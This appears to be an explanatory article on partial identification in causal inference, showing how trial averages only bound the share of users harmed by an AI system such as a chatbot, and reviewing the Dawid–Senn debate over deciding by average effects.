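# Estimating the share of users harmed by an AI system when only average effects are observable

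## The share harmed and why it cannot be counted directly

The share harmed by an AI system is the fraction of people who end up worse off with the system than they would have been with some alternative. Trials do not measure this share. Researchers give one group the system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, and another group the alternative, then compare the groups' average outcomes. The average effect can be neutral or even positive when many people are worse off.

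Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, illustrates this with an A/B test, an experiment in which an online platform randomly assigns users to its current version, A, or a new version, B. Half of the users do well under A (for example, they click or renew a subscription) and half do well under B, so the average effect of switching to B is zero. B might make no difference to anyone, or it might help every user who would have done badly under A and harm every user who would have done well. The results are consistent with either case and anything in between, so the share of users worse off under B could be anywhere from none to half. Kallus argues that a zero average effect does not justify calling such a change harmless.

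### Two outcomes for each person, one of them visible

Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace the standard notation for this problem to Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and its name, potential outcomes, to Donald Rubin. Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result that person would have with the AI system, and Y(0), the result the same person would have with the comparison. The other basic terms build on these:

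- The individual effect is Y(1) minus Y(0) for one person.
- The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over everybody.
- The share harmed is the fraction of people whose Y(1) is worse than their Y(0). Kallus calls it the fraction negatively affected, while Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, use the term treatment harm rate.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) requires two conditions for the notation: one person's outcome must not depend on what other people receive, and the treatment must have only one version. A chatbot trial may not fully meet either condition. A participant who gives up the chatbot and phones a friend instead affects the friend too, and the developer may update the model during the trial.

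Even when both conditions hold, the individual effect cannot be observed, because nobody can see both outcomes for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score at the end of the year, but not the score the same child would have had after spending that year on the old programme. Holland contrasts this with a light switch. Someone who flicks it seems to see both outcomes, dark and light, but only by assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption would look much weaker if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

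Letting each user try both options in turn does not show how the choice affects that user without a further assumption. Ding gives the example of a headache that persists without aspirin and disappears later, after the sufferer takes some. In this comparison, the sufferer before and the sufferer after are two separate units with four potential outcomes between them, and only two are known. The headache might have gone away anyway. To rule that out, one has to assume that the untreated outcome would have stayed the same over time, an assumption Ding regards as strong and untestable.

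Asking users has the same problem. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group then described how their social interactions had changed. Of their answers, 41.5% described improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions. These participants could compare the two weeks with the weeks before, but they could not know how the same two weeks would have gone with AI, so the 8.8% cannot be read as the share harmed by going without it.

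Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that even after treating a patient and seeing the result, a doctor cannot see what would have happened without the treatment.

### Four types of person

For a yes/no outcome, such as passing an exam, a person's two potential outcomes can each be 1 (doing well) or 0 (doing badly), so everyone belongs to exactly one of four types.

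| Type | With the system, Y(1) | With the comparison, Y(0) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does badly either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call these types principal strata. Epidemiologists, who often count bad outcomes such as disease, use different names. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching the subject, lists them. People who do well either way are "immune", those who do badly either way are "doomed", those who are helped are "preventive", and those who are harmed are "causal".

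Every result in a trial is consistent with two types of participant, so researchers cannot identify the harmed participants and count them. A student who fails the exam after using a chatbot may have been harmed by it, or may have been going to fail anyway. A student who passes without the chatbot may be one who would have failed with it, or one who would pass either way.

They can, however, work with totals. The people who do well with the system are the helped plus those who do well either way. The people who do well with the comparison are the harmed plus, again, those who do well either way. Subtracting one total from the other removes the people common to both:

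average effect = share helped − share harmed

Sarvet and Stensrud credit this identity to a 1986 paper by Greenland and Robins. It shows why an average is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. A trial determines the difference between the two shares, but that difference stays the same if both shares rise by ten percentage points. In Kallus's A/B test the difference is zero, and all three of the following populations would produce that result.

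| Population | Well either way | Badly either way | Helped by B | Harmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B affects nobody | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| All four types equally common | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B reverses everybody's outcome | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When the outcome is a score on a scale, the average effect also depends on how much each person gains or loses, which makes it an even poorer guide to how many people are harmed. Wu and Wang imagine ten people with the same recorded characteristics, five of whom gain 1 point from a treatment while the other five lose 0.8 points. The average effect is +0.1, but a doctor who treated all ten because of that average would leave half of them worse off.

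### What randomization settles and what it leaves open

Statisticians say that a trial reveals the marginal distributions but not the joint distribution. The marginal distributions are the outcomes in each trial group taken separately, and the joint distribution is how the two potential outcomes are paired within each person. Suppose a school announces that 60% of its pupils passed mathematics and 40% passed French. A parent cannot work out from these marginal figures how many pupils passed French but failed mathematics. The school could find out by matching the names on its two pass lists. Researchers cannot match outcomes this way in a trial, because each participant is in only one group.

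Randomizing who gets the system gives us the marginal distributions. As Greenland and Robins explain, it makes assignment independent of people's potential outcomes, so the group with the system can represent how everyone would fare with it, and the comparison group can represent how everyone would fare without it. The groups may still differ by chance, in age for instance, though a large imbalance becomes less likely as the groups grow, and the confidence interval around the average effect allows for what remains. But randomization does not reveal how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired within each person, and Wu and Wang class the share harmed among the quantities that depend on that pairing.

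For a yes/no outcome, the trial leaves only one number undetermined. Dawid and Senn arrange the four types in a two-by-two table whose row and column totals come from the trial. With those totals, anyone who knew the share harmed could work out the other three cells by subtraction.

Recruiting more participants would not determine the share harmed. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes identification problems as the difficulties that persist when the sample grows without bound, and says they are often the main difficulty. Kallus calls a quantity identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the full distribution of the data, which is the most that even infinite data could reveal. In a randomized trial, the average effect is identifiable but the share harmed is not, except in special cases where one of the outcomes is certain.

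Partial identification means that even unlimited data can only narrow a quantity to a range. The ends of the tightest range compatible with the data and the stated assumptions are called sharp bounds. In the half-and-half test, if researchers know only the users' outcomes, the sharp bounds on the share harmed are 0% and 50%. Adding participants shrinks a margin of error but does not bring the sharp bounds closer together. A trial report has to deal with both kinds of uncertainty, because researchers must estimate the bounds from a limited sample.

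Subgroup averages can reveal some of the harm that an overall average hides. Researchers usually record covariates, which are characteristics of people before the trial, such as age or baseline loneliness, and can then estimate a subgroup average effect (often abbreviated CATE) for people who share the same covariates. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of programming assistants, which may substantially benefit less experienced developers while experts gain nothing or slow down. If the experts do worse on average, some of them must be worse off individually, which the overall average might not show. The relevant group can also be small. OpenAI found that emotionally expressive use of ChatGPT's voice mode was common only in a small group of heavy users, and warned that its impact may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

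But the share harmed cannot be counted directly within a subgroup either. Wu and Wang construct two subgroups of patients in which 40% would survive without a treatment and 60% with it, an average effect of 20 percentage points in each. The treatment saves 20% of patients and kills none in one subgroup, but saves 50% and kills 30% in the other. A trial would produce identical survival rates for both subgroups, however many patients it enrolled.

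### Worse off than what, and in what respect

Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. For an AI system, the comparison might be no AI at all, an older model, a web search or a human adviser. A student who writes a worse essay with a chatbot than they would have with a tutor, but a better one than they would have with no help, is harmed relative to the tutor and helped relative to no help. The share of users harmed by a chatbot is therefore undefined without a stated alternative.

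Medicine customarily defines harm against the existing standard of care, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) do in *Counterfactual Harm*. Chatbots have no such settled standard, so trials use different comparisons. The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues comes close to a comparison with no AI, while Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, compared text and voice modes of interaction.

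The share harmed also depends on which outcome is measured. In the deactivation trial, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the control group. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or on time spent working. Each outcome has its own share harmed, and using a chatbot can make the same person both lonelier and more productive. The share also depends on when the outcome is measured. Differences in feelings of competence and autonomy appeared only in a survey two weeks after the intervention ended.

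Analysts who turn a scale into a yes/no outcome must also choose a cutoff. If "lonely" means a score above the cutoff, a user whom the system pushes from just below it to just above it counts as harmed, but a user who was already above it and becomes far lonelier does not, because that user counts as lonely with or without the system. Moving the cutoff can therefore change the share harmed even if every user's scores stay the same.

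### Three views of what to do

Researchers who accept this still disagree about which kind of harm should guide a decision. Sarvet and Stensrud distinguish counterfactual harm from interventionist harm. A person suffers counterfactual harm if their outcome is worse than it would otherwise have been, and the share harmed is the proportion of people for whom this is true. A change does interventionist harm if it lowers the expected outcome for people with the same known characteristics, which an experiment can establish. If no known characteristic distinguishes the users in the half-and-half test, switching to B does no interventionist harm, but it may do counterfactual harm to as many as half of them.

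Dawid and Senn hold that averages suffice, because a decision should rest on expected outcomes given what is known about a person, not on the outcome that never happened. Kallus would report the range of possible values for the share harmed, so that decision makers can see how many people a change might hurt. The range is especially relevant to anyone with an asymmetric utility, a scoring rule that gives more weight to making one person worse off than to making another better off by the same amount.

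Wu and Wang survey assumptions that would narrow the range, including monotonicity, which means that the system makes nobody worse off on the outcome in question (or, in the opposite version, nobody better off). *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) shows that combining data from several trials can identify the joint distribution for a yes/no outcome if the trials differ enough in their baseline results and people with the same Y(0) have the same chance of each Y(1) in every trial.

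## What two average outcomes imply about the share harmed

A trial with a yes/no outcome gives two rates: p0, the share of people who do well without the system, and p1, the share who do well with it. Together, these rates set a minimum and a maximum for the share harmed. The limits follow from arithmetic, so Dawid and Senn derive the same range as Kallus despite disagreeing about how to use it.

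### The range for a yes/no outcome

The share harmed is h. Everyone who does well without the system either also does well with it or is harmed by it, so the share who do well either way is p0 − h. Everyone who does well with the system either would have done well anyway or was helped by it, so the share helped is p1 − (p0 − h), or p1 − p0 + h. The share who do badly with the system is 1 − p1. This includes everyone harmed, so the share who do badly either way is 1 − p1 − h.

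| | Well without, Y(0) = 1 | Badly without, Y(0) = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well with, Y(1) = 1 | p0 − h | p1 − p0 + h | p1 |
| Badly with, Y(1) = 0 | h | 1 − p1 − h | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

None of the four inner cells can be negative, and each of them therefore sets a limit on h:

- h is at least 0.
- h is at most p0, because only people who would have done well without the system can be harmed by it.
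- h is at least p0 − p1. If the success rate falls by ten percentage points, at least 10% of people must be worse off.
- h is at most 1 − p1, because everyone who is harmed does badly with the system.

Combining the four gives the range:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Djebbari and Smith (2008), in *Heterogeneous impacts in PROGRESA*, credit papers by Wassily Hoeffding (1940) and Maurice Fréchet (1951), who answered the more general question of how much two marginal distributions reveal about the joint distribution. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) traces the case of yes/no outcomes to George Boole in 1854.

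The bounds are sharp because some possible population produces each value in the range. For any h between the two limits, the four shares in the table are non-negative, add up to 100% and reproduce both trial results, so the trial cannot rule out a population with those shares.

Dawid and Senn use an example in which 21% of patients recover untreated and 49% recover with treatment. The lower limit is max(0, 0.21 − 0.49), which is 0, and the upper limit is min(0.21, 0.51), which is 21%. Here are the two extremes for 100 patients:

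| Population | Well either way | Badly either way | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 21 | 51 | 28 | 0 |
| Most harmed | 0 | 30 | 49 | 21 |

In the first population, the 21 patients who would recover untreated are all among the 49 who recover with treatment. In the second, no patient is in both groups, so the treatment cures 49 patients who would have stayed ill and prevents 21 others from recovering. The average effect is 28 percentage points in both populations. The share helped is always 28 points higher than the share harmed, so it must lie between 28% and 49%.

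For the half-and-half A/B test, where p0 and p1 are both 0.5, the formula confirms the range of 0 to 50%, the widest possible for a yes/no outcome. The width of the range always equals the smallest of four rates: doing well without the system, doing badly without it, doing well with it and doing badly with it. In the recovery example, the smallest is the 21% who recover untreated. The range narrows to a single value only if one of the four rates is zero, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

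The average effect also sets an upper limit on the share harmed. If the system does at least as well as the comparison on average, at least as many people are helped as harmed, so at most half of all people are harmed.

Ranges from real trials can be nearly this wide. PROGRESA, a Mexican programme, paid poor rural families whose children attended school, and its evaluators randomly chose which villages would get it first. Among boys aged 8 to 11 in the programme villages, 61% were in school, about two percentage points more than in the comparison villages. Djebbari and Smith calculate that the programme could have brought anywhere from 2% to 40% of boys this age in the programme villages into school, and could have kept anywhere from almost none to 38% out. They concluded that the bounds were not very informative. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations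 and Social Experiments*, had reached a similar conclusion about such classical inequalities, using data from an American job-training experiment.

These calculations use only the two rates. Covariates can tighten the range, as can assumptions about how the two outcomes correlate within a person.

### Rare bad outcomes

Safety evaluations usually count bad outcomes, so it helps to restate the formula in those terms. Let b0 be the rate of the bad outcome without the system and b1 the rate with it. Substituting 1 − b0 for p0 and 1 − b1 for p1 gives:

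max(0, b1 − b0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(b1, 1 − b0)

When the outcome is rare, the upper end is b1. For example, a system cannot have caused psychiatric admissions in more people than were admitted while using it.

Suppose 0.2% of people are admitted without a chatbot and 0.3% with one. The share harmed is then between 0.1% and 0.3%. This range is only 0.2 percentage points wide, compared with 50 in the half-and-half test, because hardly anyone is admitted in either group.

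The same range is less narrow in relative terms, since its upper end is three times its lower end. Among a million users there would be 3,000 admissions, and the chatbot would have caused at least 1,000 of them and possibly all. It would have prevented no admissions if it caused only 1,000, but if it caused all 3,000, it must also have prevented the 2,000 that would have happened without it.

A falling rate of bad outcomes does not rule out harm. If the rates are reversed, so that admissions drop from 0.3% to 0.2%, the share harmed can still be anything from 0 to 0.2%. All 2,000 people per million who are admitted while using the chatbot might have avoided admission without it, if it prevented the admission of 3,000 others.

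### Outcomes on a scale

Many outcomes are scores, such as test marks or results on a loneliness questionnaire. For these outcomes, the share harmed is the share of people whose score is worse with the system than without it, by any amount. One can extend the reasoning for yes/no outcomes to scores by applying it to whether a score is above each possible cutoff.

For a score where higher is better, let F0(y) be the share of people who score y or less without the system, and F1(y) the share who do so with it. A trial measures both of these cumulative distributions. If 9% of people score 40 or less without the system and 11% do so with it, then at least 2% of people score 40 or less with the system but would have scored more than 40 without it. The system harms all of these people. The gap may be larger at another cutoff, so the lower end of the range for the share harmed is the largest value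 of F1(y) − F0(y) at any cutoff y.

The upper end comes from people who must have been helped. If 50% score 60 or less without the system and only 46% do so with it, at least 4% of people have moved up past 60. They were not harmed, so at most 96% were. Again, the cutoff with the largest gap gives the tightest limit. The range is:

largest value of F1 − F0 ≤ share harmed ≤ 1 − largest value of F0 − F1

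These are the Makarov bounds. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2006) traces them to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who asked what we can know about the distribution of the sum of two quantities if we know only the distribution of each. G. D. Makarov solved the problem in 1981. An individual effect is a difference, so we need the version for differences, which Williamson and Downs published in 1990.

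Economists brought the question to the evaluation of social programmes. In *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (1994), Clements, Heckman and Smith showed that even an ideal experiment generally cannot determine a programme's median effect. Their 1997 article developed this further, and Fan and Park worked out how to estimate the Makarov bounds from trial data. Later research applied the bounds to the overall share harmed, and *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) extends them to harm through a particular causal route.

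#### A small average gain

The range can be extremely wide when the outcome is a score. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in both groups, and the average is 0.1 standard deviations higher with the system. That difference is about the size of the effect on loneliness in the trial that asked people to give up ChatGPT.

The curve with the system is the other curve moved slightly to the right, so F1 is below F0 at every cutoff and the lower end of the range is zero. The gap between F0 and F1 is largest halfway between the two averages, at about 4 percentage points, so the upper end is 96%. *Partial identification of the distribution of treatment effects and its confidence sets* (Fan and Park, 2009) gives the general formula for the upper end with equal spreads as 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the average gain in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative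 distribution of a standard normal variable.

| Average gain (standard deviations) | Smallest possible share harmed | Largest possible share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 62% |
| 2 | 0% | 32% |

The average can rise even when 96% of people lose. This can happen if the 4% of people who would score lowest without the system score highest with it, and everyone else slips four percentiles in the ranking. Near the middle of a bell curve, slipping four percentiles lowers a score by about 0.1 standard deviations, which just cancels the overall improvement. Scores are more thinly spread away from the middle, so the same slip lowers a score by more than 0.1 and people there end up worse off. On average, the bottom 4% gain about 4.4 standard deviations each, while the other 96% lose about 0.08.

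If the bottom group moves by slightly more than the gap at the middle, nobody breaks exactly even, so the share harmed can get arbitrarily close to the limit.

Such a population would be very strange, but its trial results would be identical to those of a system that raised everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. A yes/no outcome cannot produce this result because every loss is the same size as every gain, whereas with a score, a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

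The median effect is almost as poorly determined. In the same example, Fan and Park's formulas bound it only between a loss of 1.25 standard deviations and a gain of 1.45, even though the mean effect is known to be a gain of exactly 0.1.

#### Which pairing does the most harm

Fan and Park point out that the share harmed does not reach its maximum or minimum when the system reverses everyone's rank, so that the people who would do best without it do worst with it. The table below compares four ways of pairing the two potential outcomes in the example.

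| How the outcomes pair up | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their rank | 0 | 0% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 1.4 | 47% |
| Everyone's rank reverses | 2 | 48% |
| Bottom 4% jump to the top, all others slip | about 0.9 | 96% |

Some older studies calculate the share of winners only for preserved and reversed ranks. For example, Djebbari and Smith calculated that 84% of PROGRESA households gained in consumption in 1998 if ranks were preserved, and 51% if ranks were reversed. These figures describe two possible populations, and the true share of winners could lie outside the interval between them.

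The two marginal distributions allow firmer conclusions about people who would fare worst without the system. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (Kaji and Cao, 2023) derives sharp bounds on the average effect for people in a given part of the ranking. At worst, the tenth of people who would score lowest without the system also make up the lowest tenth with it, so their average effect must be at least the difference between the averages of the two lowest tenths. In the normal example, that difference is a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, so the group must gain at least as much on average as the whole population does, although some people in it may be harmed.

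The same reasoning in reverse limits the gains of those who would score highest without the system. The top tenth can gain at most 0.1 standard deviations on average, and may lose a great deal. Kaji and Cao applied their bounds to a trial of small loans to poor households. They found that livestock holdings rose significantly among households that would otherwise have owned little, although the average effect over all households was too imprecise to be significant.

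#### Scores that can tie

The formula above assumes that practically nobody has the same score with the system as without it. Answers on a five-point scale break this assumption. Suppose that in both groups a fifth of users choose each rating from 1 to 5. F0 and F1 are then identical, and the formula gives a range of 0 to 100%. But users who would give a 1 without the system cannot give a lower rating with it, so at most 80% can be harmed. The share reaches 80% if those users give a 5 with the system and everyone else's rating drops by one point.

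Kallus gives a version that handles ties by comparing the share of users who score strictly below y with the system to the share who score y or less without it. For a yes/no outcome, this version again gives the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) establishes the same link for outcomes that are partly continuous and partly discrete.

Ties have also caused problems in the literature. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) modifies the bounds that Fan and Park had called sharp. Fan and Park were writing about continuous outcomes, and their formula can give bounds that are too wide when outcomes are tied. In the half-and-half test, it puts the share of users whom B does not help between 0 and 100%, but that share must be at least 50% because only half of the users do well under B.

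With k equally common ratings and identical results in both groups, the largest possible share harmed is 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two ratings, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A finer scale widens the range of possible shares because small losses that would appear as no change on a coarser scale count as harm.

### What the two groups' spreads add

Trial reports often give only the average and standard deviation of each group. These are enough to bound how much the individual effects vary. Let σ0 and σ1 be the standard deviations of the scores without and with the system, and r the correlation between the two potential outcomes within the same people. The variance of a difference is:

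variance of individual effects = σ1² + σ0² − 2rσ1σ0

The trial reveals σ0 and σ1 but not r. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1. Setting r to 1 gives the smallest possible variance, (σ1 − σ0)², and setting it to −1 gives the largest, (σ1 + σ0)². Taking square roots:

|σ1 − σ0| ≤ standard deviation of individual effects ≤ σ1 + σ0

*Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) proves this inequality and shows that for any averages and standard deviations, some joint distribution reaches each end of the range. Researchers who have the full distribution of scores can sometimes narrow the range, because two distributions with different shapes may not allow a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

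If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups, the standard deviation of individual effects can be anything from 0 to 20 points. At 0, the system changes everyone's score by the same amount, and at 20 it reverses the ranking of users. Equal spreads are consistent with both, so they don't show that the system affected everyone equally.

Unequal spreads show that effects differ between people. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points without the system and 12 with it, individual effects must have a standard deviation of at least 2 points. If scores are normally distributed, unequal spreads also guarantee that the system harms somebody, whatever the average effect. Suppose again that the average gain is 0.1 standard deviations, but the spread is 20% larger with the system. More people then have very low scores with the system than without it, so the system must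 have lowered some people's scores. The share harmed is now between about 2.5% and 93%.

*Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits Raudenbush and Bloom with the observation that if scores are less spread out with the system than without it, the individual effects must be negatively associated with the scores people would have had without it. This means people who would score low without the system tend to gain more from it, or lose less, than people who would score high.

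PROGRESA is another case where the spreads of the two outcome distributions can only loosely limit how much individual effects vary. In 1998 the programme raised monthly consumption by an average of about 5 pesos per person. From the two distributions, Djebbari and Smith calculated that the standard deviation of individual effects was between 12 and 261 pesos. The lower figure was large enough for them to reject equal effects at the 10% level. In 1999 the range was 3 to 224 pesos, and they could not reject equal effects. They stressed that the effects could still have differed in 1999, but that the two distributions alone did not prove it.

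### Sampling error comes on top of the range

All the ranges so far assume we know the rates or distributions exactly. In a real trial, each end of the range has its own margin of error.

In Dawid and Senn's example, the upper end of the range equals the recovery rate without treatment, 21%. With 100 patients in each group, the 95% margin of error around that figure would be about 8 percentage points. It would fall to 0.8 points with 10,000 in each group and to less than 0.1 with a million, but the range would still run from 0 to about 21%.

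For scores, the bounds are harder to estimate. The obvious method is to plot the two groups' cumulative distributions and read off the largest gaps. Fan and Park found that these estimates tend to be biased in small samples, and they developed a correction. The bias arises because the largest of many noisy gaps is likely to be one that chance has enlarged. If two groups of 100 people come from the same population and neither is given the system, the largest value of F1 − F0 will still average about 8%, which would wrongly suggest that at least 8% of people were harmed. With 10,000 in each group, the average is below 1%. Fan and Park also warn that the standard bootstrap, which calculates margins of error by resampling the data, can fail for these bounds.

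A confidence interval can be designed to cover either the whole range of possible shares harmed or only the true share. Kaji and Cao use the second kind for their own bounds, following methods by Imbens and Manski and by Stoye. This kind can be slightly shorter because, when the range is wide, the true share can be close to at most one end, so only an error at that end could leave it outside the interval. Researchers should state which kind they use, since an interval that contains the true share 95% of the time may contain the entire range less often.

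For rare outcomes, sampling error may matter more than the missing joint distribution. In the chatbot example, with admission rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would record about 20 admissions without the chatbot and 30 with it. The lower end of the range for the share harmed would be 0.1%, but with a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, so the trial could not establish that the chatbot had harmed anyone. With a million people in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.014 points, and the lower end would be clearly above zero.

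## The case for deciding by averages alone

Dawid and Senn accept that a treatment with a recovery rate of 49%, against 21% without it, might harm up to 21% of patients, but argue that this should not influence the decision to treat. They dispute the view, defended by Mueller and Pearl (2022) in *Personalized Decision Making*, that decisions are better informed when they aim at the individual's own response rather than the average response of similar people. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud set out many of the same arguments but say they promote neither side.

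### The better average leaves the fewest people badly off

Dawid and Senn's rule is to treat a patient if the average effect is positive among people with the same covariates. If the outcome is one such as survival time, the decision maker first puts a value on each possible result and then compares the average values.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the recovery rates above and no known characteristic that tells them apart. About 490 recover if doctors treat everyone, and about 210 recover if they treat no one. Each patient left untreated lowers the expected number of recoveries by 0.28, so no rule based on the same information can raise the expected number above 490. This holds whether the treatment harms nobody or 210 people, because the 490 already excludes anyone it harms.

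Suppose the doctors learned that the share harmed was 21%, the top of the range, which would make the share helped 49%. A doctor who took "first, do no harm" seriously might insist that a treatment help at least three times as many people as it harms. That would require helping 63%, so this doctor would withhold the treatment, and 21% of patients would recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how anyone could regard that as ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud make the same point about policies where the outcome is death. Giving extra weight to counterfactual harm works like a constraint on minimizing deaths, and a constraint cannot lower the minimum, so in general more people will die.

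The rule also does well by a standard its opponents might prefer, the share of people given the worse of their two options. Kallus notes that choosing by subgroup averages makes this share as small as possible. Treating all 1,000 patients gives the wrong option to those the treatment harms, at most 210 people, while withholding treatment gives the wrong option to everyone it would have helped, at least 280. Whatever the true share harmed, withholding the treatment gives the wrong option to 280 more people than treating does.

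Withholding the treatment is justified only if harming a patient by treating is worse than letting an equal harm happen by not treating. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the two look symmetric, since a doctor who withholds a drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does a doctor who gives it to someone it would save. There is a separate dispute about whether a preference for avoiding deaths caused by treatment is consistent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) show in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that it can be, provided that preferences cover both potential outcomes.

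### Nobody ever learns the individual effect

Mueller and Pearl's ideal is to treat only the patients whom the treatment helps. Dawid and Senn reply that nobody can identify these patients, before or after the decision. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home knows by evening whether that was a mistake, but a doctor doesn't find out whether treating a particular patient was.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that a health authority can count deaths and compare the totals under different policies, but it can't count cases of counterfactual harm. They also object that a government that made reducing counterfactual harm its goal would impose on everyone a belief in something that no one can confirm or refute.

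Deciding by averages also avoids the need to choose how to act on a range, which anyone using the share harmed must do. Suppose again that harm counts three times as much as benefit. A cautious doctor would plan for the worst case, in which the treatment harms 21% of patients, and withhold it. Another might take the midpoint of the range, where the treatment harms 10.5% and helps 38.5%. The share helped is then more than three times the share harmed, so this doctor would treat. Sarvet and Stensrud note that such methods can disagree even when the sample is very large.

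Even when researchers can measure the same person repeatedly under both options, the average may be the better guide. Dawid and Senn cite a study by Shumaker and Metzler that repeatedly compared, in each volunteer, how much of a drug reached the bloodstream from two formulations. There was no evidence that the ratio between the formulations differed from person to person. Dawid and Senn conclude that the average over all volunteers was a better estimate of a person's ratio than that person's own measurements. But people may differ much more in how they respond to a chatbot than in how they absorb two formulations of one drug.

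### Whether the outcome that never happened exists

The potential-outcomes notation gives each person a definite Y(1) and Y(0) before anyone chooses between them. Dawid has opposed this idea for about fifty years. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he recalls hearing Donald Rubin present it at a seminar in the early 1970s and thinking it was "absolutely the wrong way to go about things".

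He objects that the option not taken has a definite outcome only if the state of the world and the laws of physics already determine it. Suppose a chatbot picks its replies partly at random, and a user almost opened it last night but went to bed instead. If the choice of reply is truly random, there is a probability that the reply would have upset the user, but no fact about whether it would have. In that case, the share of users harmed may have no true value that better data could reveal.

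Dawid and Senn add that the idea would still fail even if determinism were true. People can base decisions only on the information they have, and when it is incomplete, they can predict outcomes only as probabilities.

Dawid accepts questions about what would happen if someone took an option that is still open. He calls these questions hypothetical and reserves "counterfactual" for suppositions that contradict what has already happened. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs a hypothetical forecast for each option, and a trial's averages can supply both.

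#### A compromise

Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, tries to reconcile Dawid's objection with the use of counterfactuals. In Judea Pearl's standard account, outcomes look random only because the model omits some of their causes, and adding those causes would make every outcome certain. Beckers agrees with Dawid that this assumption is unwarranted. He shows that even if the world is deterministic in its finest detail, a coarser description of it can leave outcomes random, and there may be no further real property that would remove the randomness if added.

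He nevertheless thinks counterfactuals can have probabilities. His method applies to models that include every cause of the outcome and contain only variables that stand for real properties. Any randomness left in such a model is pure chance, and Beckers treats the two potential outcomes as independent. This settles how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired, which a trial leaves open. If the 49% and 21% came from such a model, the share harmed would be the chance of recovering without treatment multiplied by the chance of not recovering with it:

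0.21 × 0.51 ≈ 11%

The share helped would be 0.49 × 0.79, or about 39%.

The patients in a real trial differ in unrecorded ways that affect how they would do under both options, so the share harmed could be anywhere between 0 and 21%. Beckers accepts that a complete list of causes may be very hard to find in practice. His main exceptions are systems that people have built, including computer programs and AI systems. His method might therefore apply to a chatbot's random choice of reply, but not to a lonely user's reaction to the reply.

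The compromise accepts much of Dawid's position. Beckers credits him with suggesting the independence assumption in 2000, and regards the outcome that would have followed from the other option as an artefact of the model. Where the method applies, the share harmed can also be calculated from the two recovery rates, so it gives a decision maker no information beyond those rates.

### Two definitions of harm

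Counterfactual harm concerns one person's own two outcomes, while interventionist harm concerns the average outcome among people with the same known characteristics. Sarvet and Stensrud define these characteristics as the largest set measured beforehand for which the investigators know whether the average effect is positive or negative. Interventionist harm therefore depends on what people know. If researchers discover that a drug lowers survival among carriers of some gene, giving it to known carriers becomes interventionist harm, even though the drug's effect on them has not changed. Counterfactual harm does not depend on what people know, but it is generally impossible to tell which patients have suffered it. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that interventionist harm can be determined whenever average effects can.

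Supporters of the counterfactual definition sometimes present it as the meaning of "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud reply by citing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress extend the duty not to harm to include not imposing risks of harm. When outcomes are uncertain, a doctor breaches this duty by departing from a standard of due care, and such standards often rest on average results in trials.

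Suppose trials show that a new treatment is as good on average as the old one. Doctors may then use either, even though some patients who get the new treatment would have done better on the old. A doctor can therefore meet the standard of care and still cause counterfactual harm. If meeting that standard satisfies "first, do no harm", the harm in that maxim cannot be counterfactual harm.

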